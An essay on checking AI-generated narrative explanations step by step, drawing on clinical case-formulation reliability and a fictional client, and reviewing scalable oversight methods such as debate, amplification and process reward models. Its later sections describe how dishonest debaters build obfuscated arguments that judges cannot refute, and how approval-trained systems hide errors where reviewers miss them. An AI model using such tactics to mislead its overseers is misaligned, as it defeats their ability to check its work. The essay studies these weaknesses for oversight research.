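# Checking AI narrative synthesis step by step, with evidence from clinical case formulation

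## What a case formulation is and what checking it in steps would require

A case formulation is a clinician's explanation of what a patient's psychological problems are, how they arose and what keeps them going. Clinicians usually write one early in treatment, as a paragraph or a diagram, and use it to decide what to treat and in what order. A diagnosis instead puts the patient in a category, and two people in the same category may share few symptoms or even none. *Is diagnosis enough to guide interventions in mental health?* (Macneil, Hasty and colleagues, 2012) takes this point from earlier work by Tarrier and Calam.

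Definitions of formulation vary, though most treat it as a hypothesis. Spencer (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Case Formulation in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Psychosis*, traces the first definition to the psychologists Victor Meyer and Ira Turkat in 1979. They wanted a formulation to relate all of a patient's complaints to one another, explain why the person developed them, and predict how the person would behave in given conditions. Spencer prefers a later definition by Tracy Eells, "a hypothesis about the causes, precipitants, and maintaining influences" of a person's problems. Clinicians are supposed to revise the hypothesis as they learn more during therapy.

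A formulation is one kind of narrative synthesis, which means joining many observations into one connected explanation, or the explanation that results. (Reviewers of research also use "narrative synthesis" for a method of summarising studies in words, but that is not the sense used here.) Accident investigators and intelligence analysts write such explanations too, and AI systems now write them on request. Anyone who has to rely on an AI system's explanation needs a way to check it, and one obvious way is to break it into pieces and check each one. Clinical formulation is a useful human comparison because psychologists have been measuring since the 1960s how far clinicians agree when they explain the same patient.

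### The parts of a formulation

Many clinicians sort their material under five headings, the "five Ps". Macneil and colleagues describe them roughly as follows.

- **Presenting problem:** what the patient and clinician identify as difficulties. For someone with a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, this might be losing jobs, erratic friendships and the physical after-effects of self-harm.
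- **Predisposing factors:** whatever made the person vulnerable, from a brain injury or a family history of mental illness to poverty, trauma or long-held beliefs.
- **Precipitating factors:** events shortly before the onset, such as a bereavement, a debt or heavy drug use.
- **Perpetuating factors:** whatever keeps the difficulty going, such as avoidance in an anxiety disorder or lack of sleep in mania.
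- **Protective factors:** strengths and supports that soften the impact.

The scheme is still in use. *Suicide in People With Co‐occurring Substance Use and Mental Health Conditions*, a 2026 review for mental health nurses, adapts it for judging suicide risk and adds a heading for the patient's experience of services.

The five Ps are not tied to any theory. Clinicians use them to sort facts, and could fill in all five without explaining anything. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on the thoughts and habits that sustain distress, puts causes in order. Its longitudinal diagram starts with early experience, which leads to a core belief (a deep conviction about oneself or others). The person then develops a rule for living that keeps the belief inactive, until a trigger breaks the rule and a cycle begins that maintains the distress.

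Spencer gives a worked example, adapted from Dudley and Kuyken, of a person who has begun to hear voices. As a child, the person moved through a series of foster homes because their mother had serious mental health difficulties and could not look after them. They came to believe "I am unlovable", and as an adult coped with this belief through a rule, "If I am in a relationship, then I am ok". After the relationship ended, the person "likes" someone's profile on a dating app, hears nothing for several days and thinks that no one will ever love them. They feel sad and angry, keep checking the app and harass their former partner, who threatens a restraining order. In terms of the five Ps, the foster homes, the belief and the rule are predisposing factors, the break-up is the precipitant, and the checking and harassing perpetuate the problem. The diagram adds arrows between these factors.

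Psychodynamic therapists, who look for unconscious wishes and conflicts, also need the arrows but fill them in differently. In *Psychodynamic case formulations without technical language*, Sørbye, Dahl and colleagues (2019) used an existing coding scheme to divide formulations into four components: symptoms and problems, precipitating stressors, predisposing life events, and an explanatory mechanism that links the other three. Clinicians often leave out the mechanism. Sørbye and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of 56 formulations from an outpatient clinic, in which 95% contained descriptive information but less than half dealt with predisposing events, an inferred mechanism or both.

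### A fictional client and eight claims

Irene, an invented client, is 38 and runs the payroll at a builders' merchant. She comes to a clinic in March because she sleeps about four hours a night. She tells the clinician that she checks every payroll run four or five times before releasing it, and that since Christmas she has stopped asking colleagues for help. The trouble began in December, when she underpaid forty staff and her manager went over the error in front of the whole team. The firm had changed its payroll software a month earlier and had not replaced a second clerk who had left. When the clinician asks about her childhood, Irene remembers her father reading her school reports aloud at dinner and refusing to speak to her for days after a poor mark. Her older sister, who sat at the same table, laughs the story off. The sisters talk on the phone most evenings. Irene says she keeps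 waiting for people at work to find her out.

A cognitive therapist might explain Irene's difficulties in eight claims:

1. Irene sleeps about four hours a night, checks every payroll run four or five times and no longer asks colleagues for help. (Descriptive)
2. She remembers her father reading her school reports aloud and not speaking to her for days after a poor mark. (Descriptive)
3. In December her manager went over her payroll error in front of the team. (Descriptive)
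4. She holds the core belief "I am incompetent." (Inferential)
5. She lives by the rule "If I never make a mistake, nobody will find out." (Inferential)
6. Her father's reactions to her marks led her to form the belief and the rule. (Integrative)
7. The scene in December broke the rule and reawakened the belief, which brought on her present problems. (Integrative)
8. Checking and not asking for help keep the belief alive, because she never learns that she could manage without the checking or that colleagues would think no less of her for asking. (Integrative)

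The sister's phone calls are a protective factor. They stay outside the list because the explanation does not rest on them.

A descriptive claim reports what somebody said or observed. A checker can compare claims 1 to 3 with the interview notes in minutes, although the notes can only confirm that Irene gave this account of her father and her manager. An inferential claim goes beyond the notes. Irene never said "I am incompetent"; her remark about people finding her out fits that belief, but it would also fit a belief that others are hostile. Researchers on formulation commonly distinguish descriptive from inferential parts, and they find that clinicians agree less when more inference is required.

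The label "integrative" is an addition to theirs, modelled on the linking mechanism in the coding scheme that Sørbye and colleagues used. An integrative claim is about how the parts fit together, and it needs its own label because it can be false even when every part it joins is true. Irene may well believe that she is incompetent, and her father may well have behaved as she remembers, without his behaviour having caused her belief. Her sister had the same father and drew no such conclusion from how he behaved. General knowledge about causes is of limited help here. The psychiatrist Owen, in *What is formulation in psychiatry?* (2023), wants evidence that each factor in a formulation has causal power, but concedes that causal effects are often unknown, or else numerous and small, and that they hold for groups rather than individuals. A checker might find good studies linking harsh parenting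 to anxiety in adulthood and still not know whether claim 6 is true of Irene.

### Producing an explanation and checking one

The eight claims need not record how the therapist reached the explanation. The therapist may have seen the whole pattern in the first ten minutes and written the steps down afterwards. The steps can still be checked, just as a colleague can check a mathematician's proof line by line even if the theorem began as a guess. Intuition becomes a problem when nobody checks it. In 1966 Philip Seitz described six psychoanalysts who spent three years formulating cases and agreed on very few of them. Flinn, Braham and das Nair (2014), in *How reliable are case formulations?*, note his remark that the analysts tended to rely on intuitive impressions without examining them critically.

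The distinction also affects how to interpret disagreement between clinicians. The clinical psychologist Gillian Butler, whom Flinn and colleagues cite, thinks low agreement is inevitable because there is no one correct way to formulate a case, so two clinicians with the same information and theory may produce different accounts. Sørbye and colleagues give an example in which two clinicians wrote formulations of the same patient. Both described an authoritarian father and a lifelong difficulty with decisions. Only one mentioned a frightening bleed in the patient's eye and guilt over avoiding responsibility. The other wrote about blocked aggression and a fear of being trapped in marriage by a dominant spouse. A third clinician could read both accounts and find each well supported.

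Agreement between writers is therefore different from agreement between checkers, and the clinical studies mostly measure agreement between writers. Spencer explains that researchers usually ask whether clinicians independently construct similar formulations, or whether they match a benchmark formulation written by an expert. An overseer of AI needs to know whether two competent people, given the same claim and notes, would return the same verdict. Butler's argument does little to excuse disagreement of that kind. The clinical evidence bears on this question only indirectly, and poor results among writers do not prove that checkers would do as badly, since recognising a supported claim may be easier than thinking of it.

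### Why an overseer would want steps, and what the steps must do

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give the clearest reasons for wanting something better than an overall impression. They write about AI systems that do safety research, and I am extending their argument to clinical narratives. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as correct, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but on others people make systematic errors. If developers train an AI system on human approval for these harder tasks, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers tend to miss. Explaining a person's life looks like such a task, and if it is, a reader's feeling that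 the story makes sense is poor evidence that the explanation is correct.

Splitting the story gives the overseer smaller questions, such as "Did Irene say this about her father?" instead of "Is this formulation right?" Checking each step also shows where a fault lies, so the overseer can reject claim 6 and keep claim 8. Factored cognition is the wider hypothesis that people can do hard thinking through many small, mostly independent tasks. Bowkis and colleagues caution that some pieces will still require judgement, and they consider decomposition useful only if each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They leave open whether this condition holds for the research tasks they are concerned with.

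Better evidence comes from tasks with answer keys. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reviews process reward models, which are AI systems that score each intermediate step of another system's reasoning. The support for them comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a step often has a right answer that someone can verify on the spot. Steps in open-ended work often have no such answer, and neither does claim 4 about Irene.

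Step-by-step checking of a narrative would therefore have to meet two requirements:

- Each step can be judged reliably on its own.
- Correct steps, taken together, warrant the whole.

Bowkis and colleagues similarly separate errors in single research outputs from errors in combining outputs that are each correct. In their example of the second kind, ten papers each give evidence that a new AI system is safe. Someone who counts them as ten independent findings will feel very confident, but if all ten share one unproven assumption, that confidence is misplaced even though no paper contains a mistake.

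Irene's formulation can fail in the same way. Claims 4, 5 and 6 all depend on her memory of those dinners. If her present low mood makes her remember them as worse than they were, all three claims are weaker, but a checker who took them one at a time would have no reason to notice. The formulation also implies an unlisted claim, that these eight claims are the main explanation of her difficulties. All eight could be true even if most of her trouble came from doing two people's work on unfamiliar software. Checking each claim on the list would not reveal this, because the therapist left the software out.

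Numbering the sentences of a formulation does not remove the difficulty of the synthesis, and where that difficulty falls depends on how an overseer treats the integrative claims, 6 to 8. If the overseer counts them as steps, the first requirement becomes harder to meet, because the overseer has to find people who can judge them reliably. If the overseer checks only claims 1 to 5, each step is easier to judge, but the overseer needs some other reason to believe that the pieces make up this story and not another.

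### Reliability, validity and the measures of agreement

Inter-rater reliability is how far independent judges of the same material reach the same result. Validity is whether the result is right. Ten therapists from one training course might all credit Irene with the belief "I am incompetent", which would be perfect reliability, and all be wrong. In the other direction there is a limit. When two checkers give opposite verdicts on one claim, at least one of them is mistaken, so frequent disagreement rules out high accuracy for both. Reliability is thus worth measuring first, especially where nobody has the right answers to compare with. (Statisticians draw a finer line. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, use "agreement" for how close assessments are and "reliability" for how well they tell patients apart, and complain that researchers mix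 the two.)

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. It flatters them. Judges who do not know the answer and merely guess will still coincide some of the time, which, as McHugh recounts, is why the statistician Jacob Cohen devised kappa. Kappa measures agreement on categories after a correction for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

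Suppose two checkers read the same 100 inferential claims and each marks 80 as "supported" and 20 as "unsupported". They give the same verdict on 76 claims, but chance alone could produce much of that agreement. Two people who marked claims "supported" at random 80% of the time would, on average, both mark 64 claims "supported" (0.8 × 0.8) and 4 "unsupported" (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. The checkers agreed on 8 more claims than expected by chance, out of a possible 32, so their kappa is 0.25.

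*Understanding interobserver agreement* (2005) points out that kappa, too, has a weakness, because it depends on how common the finding is. If each checker had marked half the claims as supported, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 76% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.52. If nearly every claim in an AI-written narrative reads plausibly, checkers will accept nearly every claim, and their percentage agreement will be high whether or not they can tell a good claim from a bad one.

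For numerical ratings, such as a score from 0 to 10 for how well a core belief fits a patient, researchers use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In the version that counts any difference between raters as disagreement, it is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the things rated:

ICC = variation between items / (variation between items + variation between raters + leftover error)

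A value of 1 means that the raters give identical scores, and a value near 0 means that almost all the variation in scores comes from differences between raters and from noise. Researchers report the ICC either for a single rater or for the average of several raters' scores. Averaging divides the last two terms by the number of raters, so the ICC for the average is higher. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, a 2026 study, three raters scored AI systems' answers to questions about recovery from back surgery. For the answers' relevance, the ICC was 0.15 for one rater and 0.35 for the average of three; for their overall quality, it was 0.52 and 0.77. In *Better Together*, a 2019 study in which raters scored intelligence reports against official American standards, the ICC was about 0.50 for the average of two raters, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for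 fifteen.

Readers of such studies need to check whether the ICC is for a single rater or a pooled group. A pooled ICC of 0.90 from fifteen raters measures the reliability of their averaged ratings, so the single-rater ICC is the relevant figure for an overseer working alone to check an AI system's claims. Pooling also cancels only the errors on which raters differ. If all fifteen share a bias, such as a readiness to blame parents, it will remain in their average and won't show up in the ICC.

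## Proposals to supervise AI by decomposing tasks, and what they assume

In 2018 several groups proposed ways to supervise AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not answer, or even judge answers to, without help. Work on this problem is now called scalable oversight. Each proposal breaks the hard question into easier ones, but the proposals differ in who breaks it down and which pieces a person looks at. They were written with research, engineering and public policy in mind, so applying them to Irene's formulation goes beyond what they proposed.

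### Factored cognition and the tree of subclaims

*Factored Cognition*, a project page from the non-profit research group Ought, starts from a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question, which is enough time to look up facts and do calculations but not to learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. The person is then given 100 equally able assistants, who also have fifteen minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive at once. Every assistant then gets 100 assistants too. Ought wanted to know which questions such a team could answer and which it could not.

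In a 2018 talk, Ought explained how real people could try this. Each participant opens a workspace containing one question. They can take notes, reply or write subquestions, and a different person answers each subquestion in a separate workspace. Nobody sees the others' notes or works for more than about fifteen minutes, so no participant can build up an unwritten understanding of the whole problem. This appeals to an overseer because a bad conclusion would have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed, although Ought warned that this is far from a guarantee.

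The questions and answers form a tree with the hard question at the top. An argument can have the same shape. To explain a statement s, someone gives subclaims s1, s2, ..., sn and one more claim:

(s1 and s2 and ... and sn) implies s

They can explain each subclaim in the same way, until every branch ends in a claim simple enough for a person to judge directly. The explanation also includes the claim that the subclaims imply s. Someone has to judge that claim too, because a checker who accepts every subclaim but doubts the implication still has no reason to accept s.

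Claim 4 is that Irene holds the core belief "I am incompetent." Her therapist could explain it with three subclaims: she keeps waiting for people at work to find her out, she checks every payroll run four or five times, and she has stopped asking for help. The interview notes support all three, but the implication from them to claim 4 is doubtful, because they would also fit a belief that others are hostile. The therapist could add a fourth subclaim, that Irene does not think her colleagues are hostile, but the checker would then have to judge a new implication, from all four subclaims to claim 4. Adding subclaims helps only if it leads to an implication that somebody can judge directly.

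### Amplification, reward modelling and debate

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned the idea of delegating to assistants into a way of training an AI system, which they call iterated amplification.

1. A human expert receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the AI system answers the subquestion. The expert asks several more, and may look at small parts of a long document along the way.
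3. The expert combines the replies into an answer.
4. The system trains on many such questions and answers until it can answer similar questions without the expert.
5. The expert uses the improved system as an assistant for harder questions.

At first the system answers at random and learns to answer only questions the expert could answer alone. Once it can handle simple questions, the expert can split slightly harder ones into simple pieces for it to answer, and the process repeats with still harder ones. Because an expert's time is expensive, a second model learns to imitate what the expert does.

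Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The system learned to solve them almost as efficiently as one trained directly on the correct answers. However, a hand-written program split up the tasks in place of a human expert, and the researchers say their experiments do not address whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. They are optimistic because organisations often outperform individuals, and because the method requires only that a person with several copies of the system does somewhat better than one copy alone.

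Amplification uses the tree of subquestions only to produce training examples, and Christiano and colleagues expect that the finished system may solve problems in an entirely different way, perhaps by treating them as a whole. If such a system wrote Irene's formulation, the text would come without subquestions to inspect, so the overseer would have to trust the way the system had learned.

A reward model is an AI model that learns from people's feedback to score another system's work. For work that people cannot score unaided, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, propose recursive reward modelling, which divides the evaluation into narrower tasks and trains helpers on those first. Their example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so one helper summarises the plot, another checks the grammar,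 and another reports on how the characters develop. The user then gives feedback with their help. Once trained, the novel-writing system could help people evaluate something harder.

For Irene's formulation, one helper might compare the quotations with the notes while another looks for circumstances in the notes that the formulation omits. The second helper should find the new payroll software and the clerk the firm did not replace. Leike and colleagues consider this kind of coverage essential because a system in training may do anything with an aspect of the work that nobody scores. They suggest that one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for what is missing. They leave open whether a helper's small mistakes would grow into larger ones in the systems it helps train.

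Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose using one AI agent to find flaws in another's answer. Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things. The debate is zero-sum. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In their clearest example, an agent, Alice, states how many primes there are in a range of about a million numbers. The judge cannot count them, so Alice must also say how many are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. If the total is wrong, the figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, picks out that half. Alice then divides it in the same way, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test. The judge has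 followed only one series of divisions, but the result is good evidence about the rest of the range, because Bob would have chosen a different half if Alice had lied there.

In a small experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to act as the judge. Shown six random pixels of an image, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the debates. The lying agent could choose misleading pixels but could not alter them. A debate about Irene would likewise need interview notes that both agents had to quote accurately.

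Prime counting also suits debate because the counts for each piece can be added together. Irving and colleagues are unsure whether debate gives the right result when a judge has to weigh different kinds of evidence. Suppose Bob attacks claim 6, which says that the reactions of Irene's father led her to form the belief and the rule. He points out that her sister sat at the same table and laughs the story off. Alice replies that two sisters can react differently to one father. If the debate narrows to whether the sister laughs it off, the judge can settle that from the notes and still not know whether claim 6 is true.

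### Rewarding steps instead of answers

Process supervision rewards an AI system for each correct step in its written reasoning, whereas outcome supervision rewards it only for a correct final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on school arithmetic. One system learned from final answers alone and another from worked solutions written by people. Their error rates on final answers were similar, at 23.5% and 22.3%. But when the final answer was correct, the first system's reasoning contained a mistake 19.8% of the time and the second's 11.4%. In one solution, a system trained on final answers alone wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and then gave the right total.

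*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more human feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and the researchers trained a reward model on these labels to estimate the probability that a step is correct. They scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, then generated many solutions to each test problem and selected the one with the highest score. The selected solution was correct for 78% of the problems, a clearly better result than with a reward model trained on final answers. On recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exam questions, the model trained on steps reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers.

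Someone overseeing case formulations needs step supervision more than a mathematics teacher does, because nobody knows the correct explanation of Irene's case. Uesato and colleagues recommend process feedback for such cases, where no reliable and complete measure of the outcome exists. But their evidence, like that of Lightman and colleagues, comes from problems with known answers. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the correct final answers, and they write that nobody knows how broadly the results will generalise beyond mathematics.

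Work from 2025 and 2026 has only partly filled this gap, since much of it still depends on a known answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a popular way to score steps without paying human labellers. A model continues a solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the reference answer. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) insert errors deliberately instead. They take a chain of logical reasoning that a program has verified, introduce an error at one step, recompute everything after it, and confirm that the altered step does not follow from the steps before it, so they know where the first error is. A clinic could also plant errors in a formulation, for instance by altering something Irene said, but it has no verified version of a claim such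 as claim 6 to alter.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, warns that in medicine a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning can still harm a patient. It recommends that developers judge the reasoning separately and add field-specific checks, such as comparison with guidelines. In Irene's case, a guideline would help most with claim 8. It could confirm that checking and avoidance tend to keep anxiety going, but it would contain no information about her father.

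Where no such check exists, developers can either use a second AI model as the judge or reward the first model for its own certainty, as *P2S* (2026) describes. Certainty is weak evidence when a wrong story can be as fluent as a right one, and an AI judge's verdicts are useful only if they match those of competent people. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) finds that existing step rewards work well in mathematics and coding but poorly on open-ended questions, and proposes a method for such questions.

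### What the proposals assume

The proposals differ in how they work, but all of them need someone to find a decomposition that makes the question easier. Ought argued that its system of workspaces could in principle run any computer program, so if it failed to solve a problem, that would be because no combination of short tasks had produced the right program. Claims 1 to 3 about Irene hardly need splitting, because they report what she told the clinician. Claims 4 and 5, about her belief and her rule for living, split into things she said and did and the doubtful claim that these imply the belief or the rule.

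Claims 6 and 7 are hard to break into easier parts. A therapist might divide claim 6 into three: the father behaved as Irene remembers, she formed the belief afterwards, and she would not have formed it if he had behaved differently. The third part restates claim 6 and is no easier to judge. Dividing claim 7, about the scene in December, similarly leads to the question of whether Irene would have stopped sleeping without that scene. Claim 8 is more promising because it concerns the present, and Irene could release a payroll run after a single check and see what happened. Ought was fairly optimistic about decomposing causal reasoning, but it was considering procedures that learn causes from data, and one person's childhood provides very little data.

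Each piece must also make sense with little context, or the checker has to read the whole case. Claims 1 to 3 meet this requirement, since a checker needs only the relevant passage of the notes. Claims 4 and 5 require most of the interview, because any single remark fits several beliefs. Context matters even more for claims 6 and 7. A checker who had read only about the dinners would probably accept claim 6, but might hesitate after learning about the sister. Claim 7 looks weaker to someone who knows that the firm changed its software a month before the error. Claim 8 falls in between, because checking it takes a description of Irene's habits and some general knowledge of anxiety.

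Smaller pieces can be harder to use. *ToolComp* (2025) compares reward models for AI systems that answer questions with the help of tools such as search engines. A model trained on verdicts on whole steps scored 60.25 when its training included the tool's output and 55.43 when it didn't. A model trained on verdicts on parts of steps scored 49.48 with the output and 45.70 without it. *ToolComp* suggests that very detailed labels may be noisy and may constrain what the model learns. This result is about training reward models, not about human checkers, but it is a reason not to assume that finer splitting always helps.

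Judgements of the smallest pieces have to be reliable too. Those of claims 1 to 3 should be, at least as reports of what Irene said. For the other claims, reliability has to be tested, and the results from mathematics are less reassuring than one might expect. Uesato and colleagues had two raters judge each solution. The 19.8% error rate for the system that learned from final answers is the average of the two raters' rates. Both raters found a mistake in 7.9% of its solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. They therefore disagreed about 23.8% of the solutions, which gives a kappa of about 0.25 if both flagged mistakes equally often. Kappa is lower when mistakes are rare, and they were fairly rare here because all these solutions had correct final answers, but the raters were checking only school arithmetic. Lightman and colleagues used only labellers who matched the researchers' own verdicts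 at least 75% of the time in screening.

Finally, the combining step must be sound. For Irene, this step is the unlisted claim that the eight listed claims are the main explanation of her difficulties, which can be false even when all eight are true. Barnes and Christiano met the same problem in trials with human debaters, which they describe in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater could make a set of claims that were each correct but misleading together, and the opponent, who had to pick one claim to attack, could not find a false one. They changed the rules so that the opponent could also dispute whether the claims supported the answer. The judge can then consider the combining step, but still has to assess it correctly.

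### Where the assumptions hold

A computer-checked mathematical proof meets all these conditions. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program confirms that every line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. The proof is already divided into steps, and each inference depends only on the premises it cites. The program checks exactly whether the conclusion follows from those premises, and it gets the same result every time. Irving and colleagues imagine a human judge in a similar position, who must decide whether one inference in a proof of several thousand pages is valid without knowing what the technical terms mean. They expect the idea to make readers uneasy, and ask whether people are good at such checks, which a program can do easily.

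In 2012, after about six years of work, a team led by the computer scientist Georges Gonthier completed a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, a result in the mathematics of symmetry whose original 1963 proof fills 255 pages. The program would have rejected any false inference, so nobody had to trust the team's reasoning. People still had to check that the formal statement matched the theorem as mathematicians understand it.

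No such rules allow a therapist to conclude, from a father's harshness and his daughter's anxiety, that he made her anxious. A checker can require the therapist to write out every step but must still judge, for most steps, how strongly the evidence supports them.

### Insight and the difficulty of finding a flaw

One objection to decomposition is that insight often comes all at once. People give up on a puzzle, go to bed and find the answer in the shower the next morning. Ought listed this among the cases where factored cognition was most likely to fail, along with judging a politician's statement against a sense of the subject that one can't put into words. An experienced clinician may rely on a similar sense, adjusting an impression of Irene throughout the interview without being able to say which remark was decisive. If so, perhaps no sequence of fifteen-minute subquestions could have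 produced the formulation.

The usual reply is that checking an answer takes less work than producing it. This is one of the two assumptions that Leike and colleagues' proposal rests on. Their example is the problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding the route can take an enormous amount of computation, but anyone can trace a proposed route and confirm that it works. They concede that a bare yes or no may be as hard to check as to produce, but say the user can ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to write. Someone could therefore check Irene's eight claims without having had the therapist's insight.

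The reply is convincing about what a formulation contains, but less so about what it omits. A checker has to think of a rival explanation to notice that a missing clerk and unfamiliar software might explain Irene's trouble, and this takes the same kind of insight as writing the first explanation. The reply also depends on the assumption that a competent checker can find the flaw in a wrong argument.

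Barnes and Christiano found that this often fails. They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime and offers two subclaims, that it has no prime factor smaller than some number X and that it has none larger than X apart from itself. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false but cannot tell which, because being able to tell for every X would amount to factoring the number. The dishonest debater has split an easy question into two very hard ones. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. The theory behind debate did not account for this problem because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the factors.

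They did not expect this trick to fool anyone for long, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that rest on factoring. Their concern came from debates between people about physics problems involving an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They chose judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges would find the problems hard. Each debater made a set of claims and could object to the other's. The debate then moved to one disputed claim, which the debaters broke down further.

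The dishonest debaters chose a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if it was wrong. They argued that it was true and that it supported their answer, then defended it with further subclaims of the same kind. After enough rounds, they were either defending something true or had collected so many useful falsehoods that the wrong answer was easy to support. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying, and they saw no easy way to find the flaw short of examining every claim. Checking a sample does not help much, because if one step in a thousand is false, someone who reads fifty at random has a 5% chance of reading the false one.

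They also could not find a feature that reliably distinguished these arguments from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long, with around thirty claims when less than half of the argument had been written down, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a decomposed argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believe that the arguments for many important decisions cannot meet either condition. In their view, an expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write out an argument that a layperson could verify, because that confidence rests on concepts that took years of experience to acquire.

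Irene's formulation makes only eight claims, few enough to check one by one. But even a short argument can hide a flaw if nobody can settle the individual claims. A senior colleague who has seen many overworked clerks might be rightly sure that Irene's workload explains most of her trouble. If asked which claim is false, the colleague might still not be able to choose between the belief, its origin in childhood and its reawakening in December, and the notes would not settle the question. The therapist could defend each of these as plausible, and a checker who required the colleague to name the mistake would let the formulation stand.

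*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of debate in which the critic only has to assign probabilities to the subclaims. It advises suspicion of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise subclaims. Irene's formulation is vulnerable in this way because claims 6, 7 and 8 all fail if she does not hold the belief in claim 4.

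## How uncertain steps combine into a conclusion

A checker will usually have to assign probabilities to the eight claims in Irene's formulation rather than mark each one true or false. The probabilities will be high for what she said in the interview and lower for her beliefs and their causes. The checker then has to combine them into a judgement of the whole formulation. The same probabilities can justify great confidence in it or very little, depending on how the claims are connected.

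### Chains and converging evidence

Suppose a conclusion holds only if ten subclaims are all true. Each is 90% likely, and the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of the others. The probability that all ten are true is:

0.9 × 0.9 × ... × 0.9 (ten times) ≈ 0.35

Each step seems likely to be true, but the conclusion is probably false because the probabilities of the steps multiply. The checker would need to be about 99% sure of each step to be 90% sure of the conclusion. Lightman and colleagues multiplied step probabilities in the same way to score solutions to mathematics problems.

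The calculation assumes that the subclaims are independent. If all ten rest on one document that has a 90% chance of being genuine, they are true or false together, and the whole chain has a 90% chance of being true. If instead exactly one of the ten must be false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, every subclaim is still 90% likely but the conclusion is certainly false. Ten subclaims rated 90% likely are therefore compatible with any probability from 0 to 90% for the whole chain. A checker can avoid assuming independence by estimating how likely each step is if the earlier ones are true, then multiplying those estimates.

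Evidence can also converge, so that several observations support one explanation and none of them is indispensable. Each observation has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation would be if the explanation were true than if a rival were. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds:

new odds = old odds × first ratio × second ratio × third ratio

Three witnesses tell an accident investigator that a lorry was speeding, and each report is three times as probable if it was as if it wasn't. If the witnesses saw the lorry independently, their reports together favour speeding by 27 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3), so an investigator who began with even odds should be about 96% sure. But if two of the witnesses are only repeating what the first one told them, the three reports count as one, and the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. If the investigator had good reason to begin with odds of 9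 to 1 against speeding, independent reports would make speeding likely (75%), but repeated ones would leave it unlikely (25%).

A shared source makes a chain of steps more likely to be correct throughout, because the steps tend to be right or wrong together, but it weakens converging evidence.

### Which pattern Irene's formulation follows

Irene's formulation contains both patterns. The three observations behind claim 4 (her fear of being found out, her repeated checking and her reluctance to ask for help) all support the belief "I am incompetent". A therapist might judge that each observation favours this belief by 3 to 1 over the simpler explanation that the scene in December shook her and she has no such deep conviction. Together, the three observations seem to favour the belief by 27 to 1.

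The three observations are not independent, though, even if Irene reported all of them accurately. Suppose that someone with the belief has a 90% chance of checking repeatedly and the same chance of avoiding colleagues, and that only 30% of people who are merely shaken check repeatedly. The checking then favours the belief by 3 to 1. But a public humiliation that makes someone check everything will probably also make them reluctant to ask for help. If 75% of the shaken people who check also avoid colleagues, the avoidance multiplies the ratio by only 1.2 (0.9 / 0.75). Together the two habits favour the belief by 3.6 to 1, not the 9 to 1 that would result from treating them as independent and counting the avoidance as another 3 to 1.

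The ratios also depend on the rival explanation. Each ratio is close to 1 when the rival is the belief that others are hostile, because that belief would explain the same behaviour. Multiplying the ratios still gives about 1, so twenty more observations of the same sort would not help the therapist choose between the two explanations.

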